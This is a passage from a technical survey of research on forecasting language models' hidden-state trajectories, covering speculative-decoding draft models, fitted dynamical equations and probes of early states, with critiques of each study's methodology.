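In *EAGLE-3*, the successor to EAGLE, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that extra training data barely helped the original design. They attributed this to the requirement that the draft model reproduce the large model's hidden states, so they removed that part of the training loss and trained the draft model only to predict tokens. At first, this made predictions worse after the first drafted token, because the draft model's output no longer resembled the hidden states it was trained to take as input for the next step. Including the draft model's own output in its training input solved the problem.

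Their other change was to give the draft model hidden states from low, middle and high layers instead of only the last. They reasoned that the last layer's state is specialised for the next token and therefore a poor basis for predicting the one after it. The table gives the average number of tokens gained per check by Llama 3.1 8B under greedy decoding:

| Draft model | Conversation | School mathematics |
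| --- | --- | --- |
| EAGLE-2, which forecasts hidden states | 4.05 | 4.24 |
| Without the hidden-state target | 5.37 | 5.22 |
| Also with states from several layers | 6.13 | 6.23 |

EAGLE-3 still receives each newly drawn token. Its results suggest that a hidden state contains much detail that is hard to forecast and doesn't affect the next few tokens. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding*, likewise say that draft models like the original EAGLE are limited mainly by the difficulty of matching the large model's hidden states. Teoh and colleagues did get good drafts from forecast hidden states, but they trained the large model itself to have predictable states, whereas EAGLE works with a model that wasn't trained for this.

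*Make Every Draft Count* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a system designed to reuse drafted hidden states after the large model rejects a token. Earlier designs cannot do this because every later state depends on the rejected token. The system's draft model, Lyanna, receives one real token at the start and then computes each state only from the one before it. A lookup table adds the effect of the latest token afterwards, directly to the logits.

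They tested versions without each kind of token information. Each percentage is the share of drafts accepted at that step, given that the earlier steps succeeded:

| Version of Lyanna | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 91% | 80% | 70% |
| Without the lookup table | 90% | 73% | 64% |
| Without the real token at the start | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Removing the lookup table barely affects the first step, because the draft model still has the real token there. The success rate drops at the next two steps, where the text may have branched. All three steps succeed about 51% of the time in the complete version and 42% without the table. These rates can't be compared directly with EAGLE's, because Lyanna proposes several alternatives at each step, and the step succeeds if any one of them is right.

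The 64% at step 3 also shows that a chain of states can stay useful without the sampled words as input. This is partly because some text is predictable. But the chain may also capture what the likely continuations have in common, while the lookup table supplies the part that depends on the particular word.

### Reading several tokens from one state

If a single hidden state already reveals the words several positions ahead, the path has a direction that the text so far doesn't show. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such information in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with 28 layers. In their example, the model is given "Madison Square Garden is located in" and is about to write "New". They asked whether the hidden state at "in" also contains "York".

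The simplest test used a linear map to predict the last-layer state one position later from the state at "in", then decoded the predicted state with the model's own output matrix. At layer 14, this predicted the token after the next correctly about 25% of the time. A second linear map, directly from the state to the vocabulary, did about as well. For comparison, a table of common word pairs was right 20.1% of the time.

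A more elaborate method did much better, reaching over 48%. Pal and colleagues copied the state into an unrelated run of GPT-J, behind an artificial prompt trained to bring out the state's information. However, they also supplied the tokens in between, so the model received "New" before it had to produce "York". Like EAGLE's, the method combines a hidden state with the token that settles which continuation was chosen. It also uses GPT-J's own later layers, which have learned what tends to follow "New". Running the same trained prompt without the copied state would show how much the state contributes.

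The task was easier than it would be on ordinary text because the team tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and took the passages from the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on. Accuracy also rose sharply with GPT-J's confidence, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. A hidden state seems to contain information about later words mainly where few continuations are likely.

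The best layers were in the middle of the network, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer. This agrees with EAGLE-3's gain from using earlier layers, so a path measured at the last layer may be a poor place to look for plans that extend beyond the next word.

Newer systems use the same idea to save time. Medusa attaches several small networks to the last hidden state, and each predicts the token at one future position without using the other predictions. Suppose the text will continue with "ice cream" or "hot chocolate", with equal probability. Medusa's first network gives "ice" and "hot" 50% each, and its second gives "cream" and "chocolate" 50% each, so together they give "ice chocolate" 25%. In Hydra, a later design, each prediction can depend on the ones before it.

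Chen (2026), in *EntMTP*, compared Medusa, which drafts from the last hidden state alone, with Hydra, which also uses the words already drafted. On Vicuna-7B with random sampling, Medusa produced 2.51 tokens per pass on school mathematics and Hydra 2.86. The gap was smaller on code, where Medusa produced 2.87 and Hydra 3.06. A model without drafting produces one token per pass. The last hidden state alone can thus be used to predict the next few tokens fairly well, and adding the drafted words improves the prediction.

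How much of a draft is accepted depends only weakly on the local entropy. In mathematics and code, the best predictors of the next draft's accepted length were based on entropy, but their correlations with that length were below 0.22. Switching between short and long drafts at each step made generation only 0.5% to 2.1% faster than the best fixed plan.

### What 500 earlier states can reconstruct

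What most strongly suggests a predictable path is Lubana and colleagues' figure of up to 80% for the variance that the previous 500 states account for. To compute it, they approximated each state $x_t$ by a weighted sum of earlier ones,

$$\hat x_t=a_1x_{t-1}+a_2x_{t-2}+\dots+a_{500}x_{t-500},$$

and chose the weights that brought the sum as close as possible to $x_t$. This requires knowing $x_t$. If two earlier states are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the next one is (7, −4), the weights 7 and −4 reproduce it exactly. They would do equally well for any other point in the plane, so the perfect fit reveals nothing about where the path was going. A forecaster has to choose the weights before seeing the next state.

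The calculation shows that a new state rarely falls outside the region that earlier states cover. But that region may be much the same for every text. If a few hundred directions account for most of the variance of all hidden states at a layer, 500 states from an unrelated document would reconstruct a new state almost as well as earlier states from the same text. Comparing the two reconstructions would show how much the particular text matters.

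The same team's evidence that states change along a text also needs some care. For the correlations, they used the cosine similarity between each state and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. To measure how many dimensions the states occupy at one position, they took pairs of states $x$ and $x'$ from different texts, scaled them to length 1, and computed

$$d=\frac{1}{\mathbb E\big[(x\cdot x')^2\big]}.$$

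If the states are spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d$ equals $k$. But the formula doesn't subtract the average state, so an offset shared by all the states limits $d$. When the average cosine between states is 0.5, $d$ can't exceed 4, however varied the states are otherwise. Lubana and colleagues interpret the steady growth of $d$ as a sign that the model needs more concepts as the context gets longer. But $d$ would also grow if the shared offset shrank along the text.

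### A slow part and a new part

Lubana and colleagues then built a method, Temporal Feature Analysis, that splits each hidden state into a part that earlier states can supply and a part that is new. The predictable part is a weighted average of features from earlier states. A sparse autoencoder describes what is left. They trained the method on a billion tokens from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and measured how much variance it accounted for:

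| Share of variance accounted for | Stories | Web text | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both parts together | 73% | 79% | 75% |
| New part alone | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Predictable part alone | 11% | 17% | 14% |
| A version trained with only a predictable part | 29% | 40% | 33% |

The bottom row is the closest the paper comes to a forecast, and its score is far below 80%. It isn't a true forecast because the method weights earlier states by comparing them with the current one. A method without that comparison might score lower, although a larger network than this single attention layer might score higher.

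In the two-part method, the predictable part also makes up 74% to 81% of the length of the reconstructed states but at most 17% of their variance. Both can be true because a constant component adds to a vector's length but not to its variance. If a state is always either (10, 3) or (10, −3), the first coordinate supplies most of the length and none of the variance. The 80% of length measures something different from the 80% from the projection, although Lubana and colleagues regard the two figures as agreeing.

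The split into a predictable part and a new part separates slow changes from fast ones. The team broke the hidden states of short stories into waves and found about half of the signal in the slowest tenth of the frequency range, meaning cycles of roughly 20 tokens or more. If the points were unrelated, that tenth would hold a tenth of the signal. Some of the excess may be a constant offset, which counts as infinitely slow. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow waves and 0.18 against the fast ones. The new part scored 0.19 against the slow waves and 0.75 against the fast ones.

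In plots of a conversation, the predictable part follows a smooth curve, while the new part zigzags. Tortuosity, which is higher for more winding paths, was about 2 for the predictable part and 25 to 30 for the new part. The team measured it on a flat plot made with UMAP, which distorts distances much as t-SNE does. A more basic problem is that averaging makes almost any path smooth. Even for completely random points, consecutive running averages of 50 points have a correlation of 0.98, because they share 49 points.

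The same objection partly applies to the finding that the predictable part stays similar within an event in a story and changes between events. Words in the same event are also closer together in the text, so their averages share more points. Comparing word pairs from the same event with equally spaced pairs from different events would separate the effect of events from the effect of this overlap.

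One experiment suggests that the predictable part is more than a by-product of averaging. Gemma read random walks on a three-by-three grid of unrelated words, and part of its final state was then replaced with the same part for another word on the grid. Replacing the predictable part shifted the model's next-word predictions to that word's neighbours for four of the nine words. Replacing the new part worked for only two of those four, and the same test with ordinary sparse autoencoders essentially failed.

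The split between the predictable part and the new part depends on training, because information in the state can be assigned to either one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the new part sometimes accounted for almost all of the state until Lubana and colleagues changed how they enforced sparsity. At layer 26 of 32, the predictable part no longer dominated. They suggest that late layers discard context that isn't needed for the next token, which would make the last layer the worst place to look for a smooth path.

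### Where the path is smoother than the text

The evidence is against a smooth path at the scale of single tokens. The new part of each hidden state makes up most of the variance and changes with each token, and draft models need the chosen token to predict it. Changing a single token can also make the states diverge abruptly.

Over tens of tokens the picture is different. Suppose that 30% of the variance belongs to a slow part that hardly changes within 20 tokens, and 70% to a fast part that is unrelated from one token to the next. A forecaster who knows the slow part exactly gets an R squared of 0.30 for the next state. Averaging 20 states leaves the slow part at 30 but reduces the fast part from 70 to 3.5, so R squared for the average is

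$$\frac{30}{30+3.5}\approx 0.90.$$

If each token has an entropy of 3 bits, determining 20 tokens takes 60 bits, and the forecaster still has none of them. The average is easier to predict because it omits most of those bits. This may explain why linear forecasts from one sentence to the next have had some success.

The slow part of a middle-layer path is therefore smoother than the sequence of words, but the comparison is partly unfair because averaging also makes text smoother. A reader of a cookbook can be fairly sure that the next paragraph will be about food without knowing any of its words. A fair test would average ordinary word embeddings over the same 20 tokens and check whether the average of the hidden states is still easier to predict than the average of the embeddings.

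## Fitted models: low-dimensional equations for hidden-state sequences

If part of a hidden-state path changes slowly over tens of tokens, a short equation might describe how it moves. Researchers look for one in four steps:

1. Choose a stride. Most take one hidden state per sentence, because steps from token to token mostly follow individual words.
2. Project each hidden state onto a few dozen directions, usually the leading principal components, to get a shorter vector $x_t$.
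3. Fit a rule that predicts $x_{t+1}$ from $x_t$.
4. Compare the rule's forecasts with the real states on texts that played no part in steps 2 and 3.

Projection makes the fitting manageable. A linear map between states with 4,096 coordinates has about 17 million entries, while one between states with 40 components has 1,600. But the fitted rule can't forecast whatever the projection removes.

The simplest rule is a linear map,

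$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+c.$$

With a single coordinate, $A=0.5$ and $c=3$, a path that starts at 10 moves to 8, 7 and 6.5, and eventually settles at 6. Every other starting point also leads to 6.

A switching linear system has several such maps and a hidden regime $z_t$ that selects one of them at each step:

$$P(z_{t+1}=j\mid z_t=i)=T_{ij},\qquad x_{t+1}=A_{z_t}x_t+c_{z_t}+\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. If a second regime has $c=-3$, the path heads for 6 in one regime and −6 in the other.

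A stochastic differential equation describes motion in continuous time,

$$dx=\mu(x)\,dt+B(x)\,dW,$$

where the drift $\mu$ gives the average direction and speed, $B$ sets the size of the noise, and $W$ is a continuous random walk. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process has a drift of $-\alpha x$. Text has no moments between tokens, so in practice researchers fit a version with separate steps.

The noise term in a fitted equation combines the randomness of sampling new words with the error from ignoring the rest of the context. Only the sampling is random, because, as *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) points out, the tokens so far determine every hidden state exactly. Researchers could separate the two by generating many continuations of the same text. The spread of the continuations' hidden states comes from sampling, and the gap between their average and the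 equation's forecast is the equation's error.

### Four regimes of reasoning

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) collected about 9,800 chains of thought from eight open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the last layer's hidden state at each sentence boundary. This gave about 40,000 transitions, or roughly four per chain. Forty principal components explained about half of the variance.

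One linear map predicted the next sentence's state with an R squared of 0.51. Its errors fell into clusters, which they took as a sign that the models switch between regimes. They settled on four and suggest that these correspond to phases such as breaking a problem down, composing the answer, exploring, or getting stuck in a failing loop. The switching model reached 0.68 on new paths. In a separate comparison its score was 0.74, a difference they don't explain:

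| Version | R squared |
| --- | --- |
| Four regimes, 40 components | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, no projection | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 components | 0.58 |
| One linear map, no projection | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each with a constant drift | 0.35 |

They also tested whether the equations transfer. A switching model fitted to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics scored 0.73 on that material, 0.65 on Llama's answers to general-knowledge questions, and 0.48 on mathematics by Mistral-7B. The 0.73 is higher than the model would score on new texts, because in these tests they fitted and evaluated each equation on all the paths.

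### Checks on the 0.68

Weather forecasters compare a new method with two trivial ones, predicting no change and predicting the average. Carson and Reisizadeh report neither comparison. If neighbouring states have a correlation of $\rho$, the best linear forecast has an R squared of $\rho^2$, and predicting no change has an R squared of $2\rho-1$. A linear R squared of 0.51 implies a $\rho$ of about 0.71, so predicting no change could have an R squared as high as 0.43. The linear map's squared error would then be only 14% lower than that of predicting no change.

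The second baseline would be the average of the states so far in the same text. States lie in different regions of the space depending on the model and question set. If half of the variance lay between texts, predicting each state with its text's average would give an R squared of 0.5 without modeling how states change from one step to the next.

A more serious problem with the four regimes is that the model assigns them partly using later states. The main text describes the regime probabilities as based on the states up to the present, but they come from the forward-backward algorithm, and the appendix computes them from the whole sequence, including the state to be predicted. Suppose a coin toss moves a path up or down by one unit at each sentence. Nobody can predict the direction, but a model with an "up" regime and a "down" regime would get every step right if the regime were inferred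 from the step itself.

The gain from adding regimes could come entirely from using later states to estimate the regime probabilities. Going from one regime to four raised R squared from 0.58 to 0.74, which removes 38% of the remaining error. If the errors along one direction are normally distributed, knowing only their sign removes 64% of the variance in that direction. That sign alone could therefore produce the whole improvement if 60% of the error lay along that direction. A fair test would be to recompute the forecasts using regime probabilities estimated from past states alone.

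Filtering makes the result even harder to interpret. Carson and Reisizadeh dropped every transition of length 10 or less in their units, to remove what they call jitter. Predicting no change works best on these short steps, and a real forecaster can't know in advance which steps will be short. The filter can also create clusters. If steps along one direction follow a bell curve around zero, removing the middle leaves two humps.

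They justify measuring once per sentence by reporting that sentence steps are orders of magnitude longer than token steps. That is hard to reconcile with Anderson's zigzag paths, because if the states of neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.2, unrelated states are just 12% further apart than neighbouring ones.

It is also unclear how one equation covered all eight models. Hidden states have 2,048 coordinates in Gemma-2B and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B, so no single matrix fits both. Each model could have its own 40 components, but the third component in one model need not correspond to the third in another. A low transfer score between models may therefore reflect mismatched coordinates as much as different dynamics.

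It is also unclear whether the score of 0.68 covers the full states or only the projected ones. The switching equation predicts no change in directions outside its 40 components, and those directions hold half of the variance. Even with perfect forecasts within the 40 components, the overall score could reach 0.68 only if predicting no change scored at least 0.36 on the rest. Otherwise, the 0.68 must refer to the projected states alone, and it isn't comparable with the 0.51 for full states.

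### Shifting beliefs

Carson and Reisizadeh then applied the method to misinformation. They had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B write chains of about 50 sentences on twelve themes, such as vaccination, and inserted misleading prompts into some of them. After each sentence they asked the model whether the false claim was true and computed a belief score,

$$\text{belief}=\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}.$$

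Most chains stayed near 0 or jumped towards 1. A switching model with three regimes (factual, uncertain and misinformed) predicted the next projected state with an R squared of 0.72 for Llama and 0.69 for Gemma. It also predicted which side the final belief would fall on, with 88% accuracy for Llama and 85% for Gemma.

A recurrent neural network, which can in principle learn more complicated rules, scored far lower than the switching model at predicting the next state. We would expect this gap if only the switching model could look ahead. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the paper's text gives the recurrent network's R squared as 0.57 to 0.58 and its table gives 0.46 to 0.48. The paper does not compare its forecast of the final belief with an obvious baseline, a guess based only on whether the chain contained misleading prompts. It also does not report how early in the chain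 the forecast was made.

The simulated belief curves looked much like the real ones, including the sudden jumps. But the simulations added pushes estimated from the misled chains, so the equation didn't produce the jumps on its own.

### A follow-up with more controls

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) fitted switching systems to four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version with extra training in reasoning. Instead of principal components, they used an encoder that learns to place neighbouring sentences close together. Such an encoder could make any path look orderly, so they also trained it on pairs of sentences that weren't neighbours. The differences between base and reasoning models remained.

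The most consistent difference was that reasoning models switched regimes less randomly. Despite the paper's title, persistence (the chance of staying in the same regime) did not rise in every pair. It rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in the Llama pair but hardly changed in two of the three Qwen pairs.

The regimes again come from the whole sequence, including the states being forecast. Forecasts got worse when the team assigned the regimes at random, but this would also happen if the original regimes helped only because they were chosen using later states. Shuffling the sentences is a better control, and it made the switching model worse than a single linear rule. If the team refitted the model to the shuffled sentences, the use of later states can't be the whole explanation, because the refitted model could use them too.

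One application used only the hidden states computed so far. It scored four unfinished solutions after a quarter of the token budget, continued the highest-scoring one and added some fresh attempts. This beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 settings, with an average gain of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. The score combined the regimes with other features of the hidden states, so the gain may not come from the fitted equation.

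### Jumping to the last state

Anderson asked whether a model's final hidden state can be predicted from the first without using the states in between. He expected the answer to depend on the shape of the paths, which he compared between Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many principal components hold 95% of the variance, first for the starting states of all problems and then within a typical path. The figures for single paths follow from the ratios he reports. Alignment is the average cosine between each path's overall movement and the average movement for paths in the same subject.

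| Subject | Components across starting states, 8B → 70B | Components within a path, 8B → 70B | Change in alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 501 → 274 | 51 → 280 | +0.22 |
| Science | 237 → 235 | 51 → 228 | +0.15 |
| Code | 115 → 92 | 103 → 84 | +0.18 |
| Mathematics | 501 → 501 | 51 → 51 | −0.01 |

Anderson concludes that legal reasoning "crystallises" in the larger model, that science and mathematics stay "liquid", and that code forms a "lattice" of separate strategies. The first column is not evidence about reasoning, because the starting state is taken at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Code had only 164 problems, so its count could not exceed 163.

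The repeated values look like the result of a computational limit. A program that computes only 500 components, or 50 for a single path, can return 501 or 51 when those components fall short of 95%. If that happened here, the constant 501 in mathematics doesn't show that the geometry stayed the same. The tenfold "untangling" that he reports for law would also be unreliable, since it is mainly due to the jump from 51 to 280 within single paths.

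Alignment also has a simpler explanation. Every path starts at the same kind of formatting token and many end at a similar closing token, so the movement between them would be much the same for any problem.

Anderson trained small networks to jump from the first hidden state to the last. The best one also received the first step of the path. On legal questions with the 8-billion-parameter model, a decoder trained on the predicted final states identified the right answer token 63.6% of the time, about 10 points above baseline. But the first state already reflects the whole question, so a probe trained to predict the answer directly from it might do equally well. Without this comparison, the result doesn't show that the network learned to predict the outcome of the reasoning. Anderson doesn't report this accuracy for the other subjects or the larger model, so the claim that path shape determines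 how well the jump works is untested.

### Equations borrowed from physics

Some researchers begin with an equation from physics instead of fitting one. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *Dynamic Manifold Evolution Theory*, propose that a hidden state rolls downhill on an energy landscape $V$ while the context $u$ pushes it:

$$\frac{dh}{dt}=-\nabla V(h)+g(h,u).$$

The paper never estimates $V$ or $g$. Its experiment generated 400 continuations of "The future of AI is", each 100 tokens long, and compared features of their hidden-state paths with the quality of the text. The theory links smoother paths to more fluent text, but the paper measures smoothness by average step length, which is larger for jumpier paths. Longer steps went with more predictable text, which is the opposite of the theory's claim. The paper also treats time in the equation as transformer layers, but the experiment follows paths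 across tokens. The main evidence for attractors is two clusters on a plot, but clusters alone don't show that paths return after a disturbance.

Tomaz, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum–Point-Perplexity Mechanics in Large Language Models*, looked for a conserved energy. They multiplied the squared step length by the inverse of the probability $p_t$ that the model gave the chosen token:

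$$E_t=\tfrac12\|h_t-h_{t-1}\|^2\times\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

They report a typical variation of 9.4% across trained models with up to 3 billion parameters, and only 2.2% with random weights. However, the table behind these figures lists the variation in the logarithm of the energy $E_t$. This logarithm averages about 9, so a 9.4% variation is a standard deviation of 0.85, which means the energy itself typically varies by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

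The random-weight result suggests that no physical law is at work. An untrained model's probabilities differ little from step to step, and unrelated states of similar length are all about equally far apart, so both factors are nearly constant on their own. In a frictionless pendulum, by contrast, kinetic energy rises exactly when potential energy falls. Shuffling the probabilities among the steps and checking whether the energy varies more could test for such a trade-off.

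They also derive an equation of motion for $u_t$, the latest step divided by its squared length:

$$u_{t+1}-u_t=\tfrac12\,\nabla_h\ln p_t,\qquad u_t=\frac{h_t-h_{t-1}}{\|h_t-h_{t-1}\|^2}.$$

It follows from the energy terms they assumed, not from how a transformer works. They don't report a direct test, which would use it to forecast the next step.

### Koopman methods

A linear rule can describe curved motion if the state includes enough extra coordinates. Take the system

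$$x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=0.5\,y_t+x_t^2.$$

The system $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t$, $y_{t+1}=0.5\,y_t+x_t^2$ is nonlinear because of the squared term. Adding a third coordinate $w=x^2$ makes it linear, since $w_{t+1}=0.81\,w_t$ and $y_{t+1}=0.5\,y_t+w_t$. The Koopman operator extends this idea to all functions of the state. Dynamic mode decomposition approximates the operator with a matrix, which researchers fit by least squares to pairs of successive states. The matrix's eigenvalues show which patterns fade, grow or oscillate.

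A matrix can fit a single text perfectly just because the path has few points relative to its dimensions. For a path of 500 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, some matrix will almost always reproduce every step, even if the hidden states are shuffled, so the matrix can only be tested on steps that were not used to fit it.

Few Koopman studies track hidden states during generation. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDIntel*, decompose states recorded while a model processes a sentence to rank words by their importance to a classification. Akrout and Wilson (2026), in *Guarantees on Dynamical System Distinguishability for LLM Token Generation*, use embeddings of the output tokens to separate false answers from correct ones. They prove that two linear systems can produce nearly the same distribution of points while following very different rules, so the order of the states can add information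 beyond their distribution. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) uses similar embeddings to detect unsafe text.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) reports that one linear operator accounts for about 99% of the variance in the next layer's state. This result does not indicate how well a linear operator would fit the states from one token to the next, because each layer only adds an update to the previous layer's state.

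The closest match is *ReLaX* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which fitted Koopman matrices to last-layer states from generated reasoning. The team measured the spread of the eigenvalues' sizes and rewarded a wide one during reinforcement learning, to stop models from settling into rigid habits too early. Without the reward, this spread and the entropy of the next token both fell quickly in the first 50 training steps. Image-and-text models trained with the reward had a relative gain of about 10%. The measure is useful for training, but the team doesn't use the matrices to forecast states, so the gain doesn't show that the linear rule is accurate.

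### What a fitted equation has to forecast

An equation that explains a path should also predict how it continues. To test this, a researcher gives the equation the states so far, runs it on its own output for ten or twenty sentences, and compares the result with the model's actual states. Small errors at each step add up. If every coordinate has the same correlation between neighbouring sentences, a linear rule with an R squared of 0.51 at one step has an R squared of 0.26 at two steps and 0.03 at five. With random sampling, no forecast can predict which continuation the model will write, so the equation should predict the average and spread of many continuations.

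The baseline matters more as the forecast gets longer. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) compares a learned predictor with straight-line extrapolation,

$$\hat x_{t+m}=x_t+m\,(x_t-x_{t-1}),$$

and treats a large improvement as a sign of nonlinear structure. But if the states are unrelated points, the straight line's squared error is 6 times that of the average at one step ahead and 62 times at five. A predictor could beat it easily just by learning the average. An equation should instead beat "no change" and the average of the text so far, and do better on real paths than on surrogate paths with the same correlations.

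A fitted equation should also work on prompts and subjects not used in the fitting, with the projection, the number of regimes and all other settings fixed in advance. Even an equation that passes these tests might only summarise patterns in the text, such as the usual order of steps in a solution. If it describes how hidden states produce later ones, it should also predict the path that follows when a researcher moves the hidden state somewhere new.

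## Probe studies: forecasting the outcome from early hidden states

A probe can forecast the result of a solution from an early hidden state alone. Researchers record this state, let the model finish, and note whether the final answer is right. They then train the probe to predict that result and test it on new problems. The state may come from the end of the prompt, the first few tokens or the first reasoning step.

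The probe has to predict the outcome better than simpler methods do. One such method is a classifier that reads the same text without the hidden states. Others use the solution's length or the probabilities the model gave its own tokens, since long solutions and those with low token probabilities fail more often. The hardest baseline to beat is the difficulty of the question, because anyone who knows that a question is hard can predict failure without looking at the attempt.

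### How a probe can succeed by recognising hard questions

A probe can have a high AUROC even if it can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, then makes ten at a hard problem and gets one right. A probe scores every attempt at the easy problem 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1. Pairing each right attempt with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. In 81, the right attempt is at the easy problem and the wrong one at the hard problem, so the probe ranks them correctly. In 18, both attempts are at the same problem and tie, which counts as half. In the last pair, the right attempt is at the hard problem and the wrong one at the easy problem, so the probe ranks them incorrectly. Its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90.

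Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the AUROC within problems is 0.5 and the AUROC between problems is 0.99. Many studies collect only one attempt per problem, so $\lambda$ is zero and even a perfect AUROC can't show that the probe distinguishes right attempts from wrong ones at the same problem.

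Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The forecast for each solution was the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, and most problems had only one other attempt. This forecast reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the question or the solution.

### Before the first token

The hidden state at the end of the prompt is the same for every attempt at a question. When answers are sampled randomly, a probe on this state can therefore forecast only the model's overall chance of success on that question.

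Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, tested such forecasts on three collections of mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with greedy decoding. They balanced the data so that half of the answers were right. Their probes predicted success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy before the model wrote anything. BERT, a small language model that they trained to make the same forecast from the text, was 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points less accurate. For Llama, they also tested whether later states helped:

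| Accuracy of the forecast | Before the first token | Halfway | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad problems | 76.4% | 76.5% | 75.9% |
| Chinese school problems | 69.1% | 67.2% | 70.9% |
| Multiple-choice algebra | 60.0% | 60.1% | 69.4% |

Only the algebra forecast clearly improved. For the other two collections, the probe may have learned mostly which questions are hard for Llama, and reading the solution doesn't change how hard a question is.

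Probes can also forecast more than correctness. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on prompt states to predict six features of the coming response: its length, its number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would introduce, which multiple-choice option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement would match the facts. In one example of the animal task, the story prompt began with a car named Dependable, and the model's next sentence introduced a parrot.

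All six forecasts beat chance, even when the team trained the probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The correlations for length and number of steps were strong in instruction-tuned models and weaker in base models. Within a model family, forecasts improved with model size.

The results that Dong and colleagues call planning could have a simpler explanation. A request to explain why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, so a classifier that reads only the prompt text could also predict length to some extent. The team mainly compares its probes with chance rather than with such a classifier. For easy multiple-choice questions, the model may work out the answer while reading the prompt, in which case the explanation it then writes is not part of a plan to reach that answer. The team also found that forecasts of the animal and of correctness were good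 at the start of a response, worse in the middle and better again near the end. If the model steadily followed a plan, the plan should stay readable throughout, although the same probe may fit the middle states less well. The team leaves open whether these states influence the response.

### The first four tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used hidden states from just after the start of the reasoning to predict the outcome. The study had Qwen3-8B attempt 750 easy and 750 hard competition problems once each, leaving out those of medium difficulty. A probe on the last layer's states for the first four reasoning tokens reached an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that combined next-token uncertainty with the number of tokens so far reached at most 0.59. The token count can't help this baseline, though, because it is the same for every solution at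 any fixed cut-off.

Combining easy and hard problems makes a high score easy to get. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a forecast based only on a problem's group would reach an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. Some of that may also come from differences in difficulty, since each group covers two of the benchmark's five levels.

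The probe's AUROC stayed near 0.8 for about the first 100 tokens, then declined. David attributes the decline to a change in the sample, since short solutions to easy problems have ended by then, leaving a growing share of hard problems. A falling AUROC therefore doesn't show that hidden states lose information as a model reasons.

Bulut rebuilt this test with public data that included 256 attempts at each of 128 problems, all by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The probe's AUROC at four tokens was 0.849 across problems, close to David's result. Bulut then compared attempts at the same problem, using the 22 problems with enough variation in outcome. The AUROC fell to 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). The probe was also no better than chance at any of nine later points up to 512 tokens.

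A probe trained specifically to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem reached an average AUROC of 0.556 at best. On three problems, however, the first four tokens did separate them, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. In two of these, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter because the model answered without much reasoning. Early states can therefore contain information about a particular attempt, but in this data they rarely do.

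One part of David's result didn't carry over to Bulut's version, where even the AUROC across problems fell to 0.586 by token 16. Bulut concludes that the first few states contain an echo of the prompt that soon fades. The two studies used different models. They also gave the models different amounts of time to finish, which could matter a great deal.

### When "wrong" means unfinished

David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Of the 1,500 solutions, 566 reached that limit, and the accuracies above imply that about 620 were wrong. If solutions without a final answer counted as wrong, most of the failures may have been solutions that were cut off. The probe would then be forecasting length, which Dong and colleagues showed can be predicted from the prompt. Solutions in Bulut's data could be up to 32,000 tokens long.

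Afzal and colleagues used the same limit of 512 tokens. Their Olympiad solutions by Llama averaged 402 tokens, so many probably reached it.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, shows how large this effect can be. On school mathematics problems with a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of a model's answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grading program could read were correct. A probe trained on labels from the 224-token runs would have learned mainly to predict which solutions were long.

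### "Hidden error awareness" at the first step

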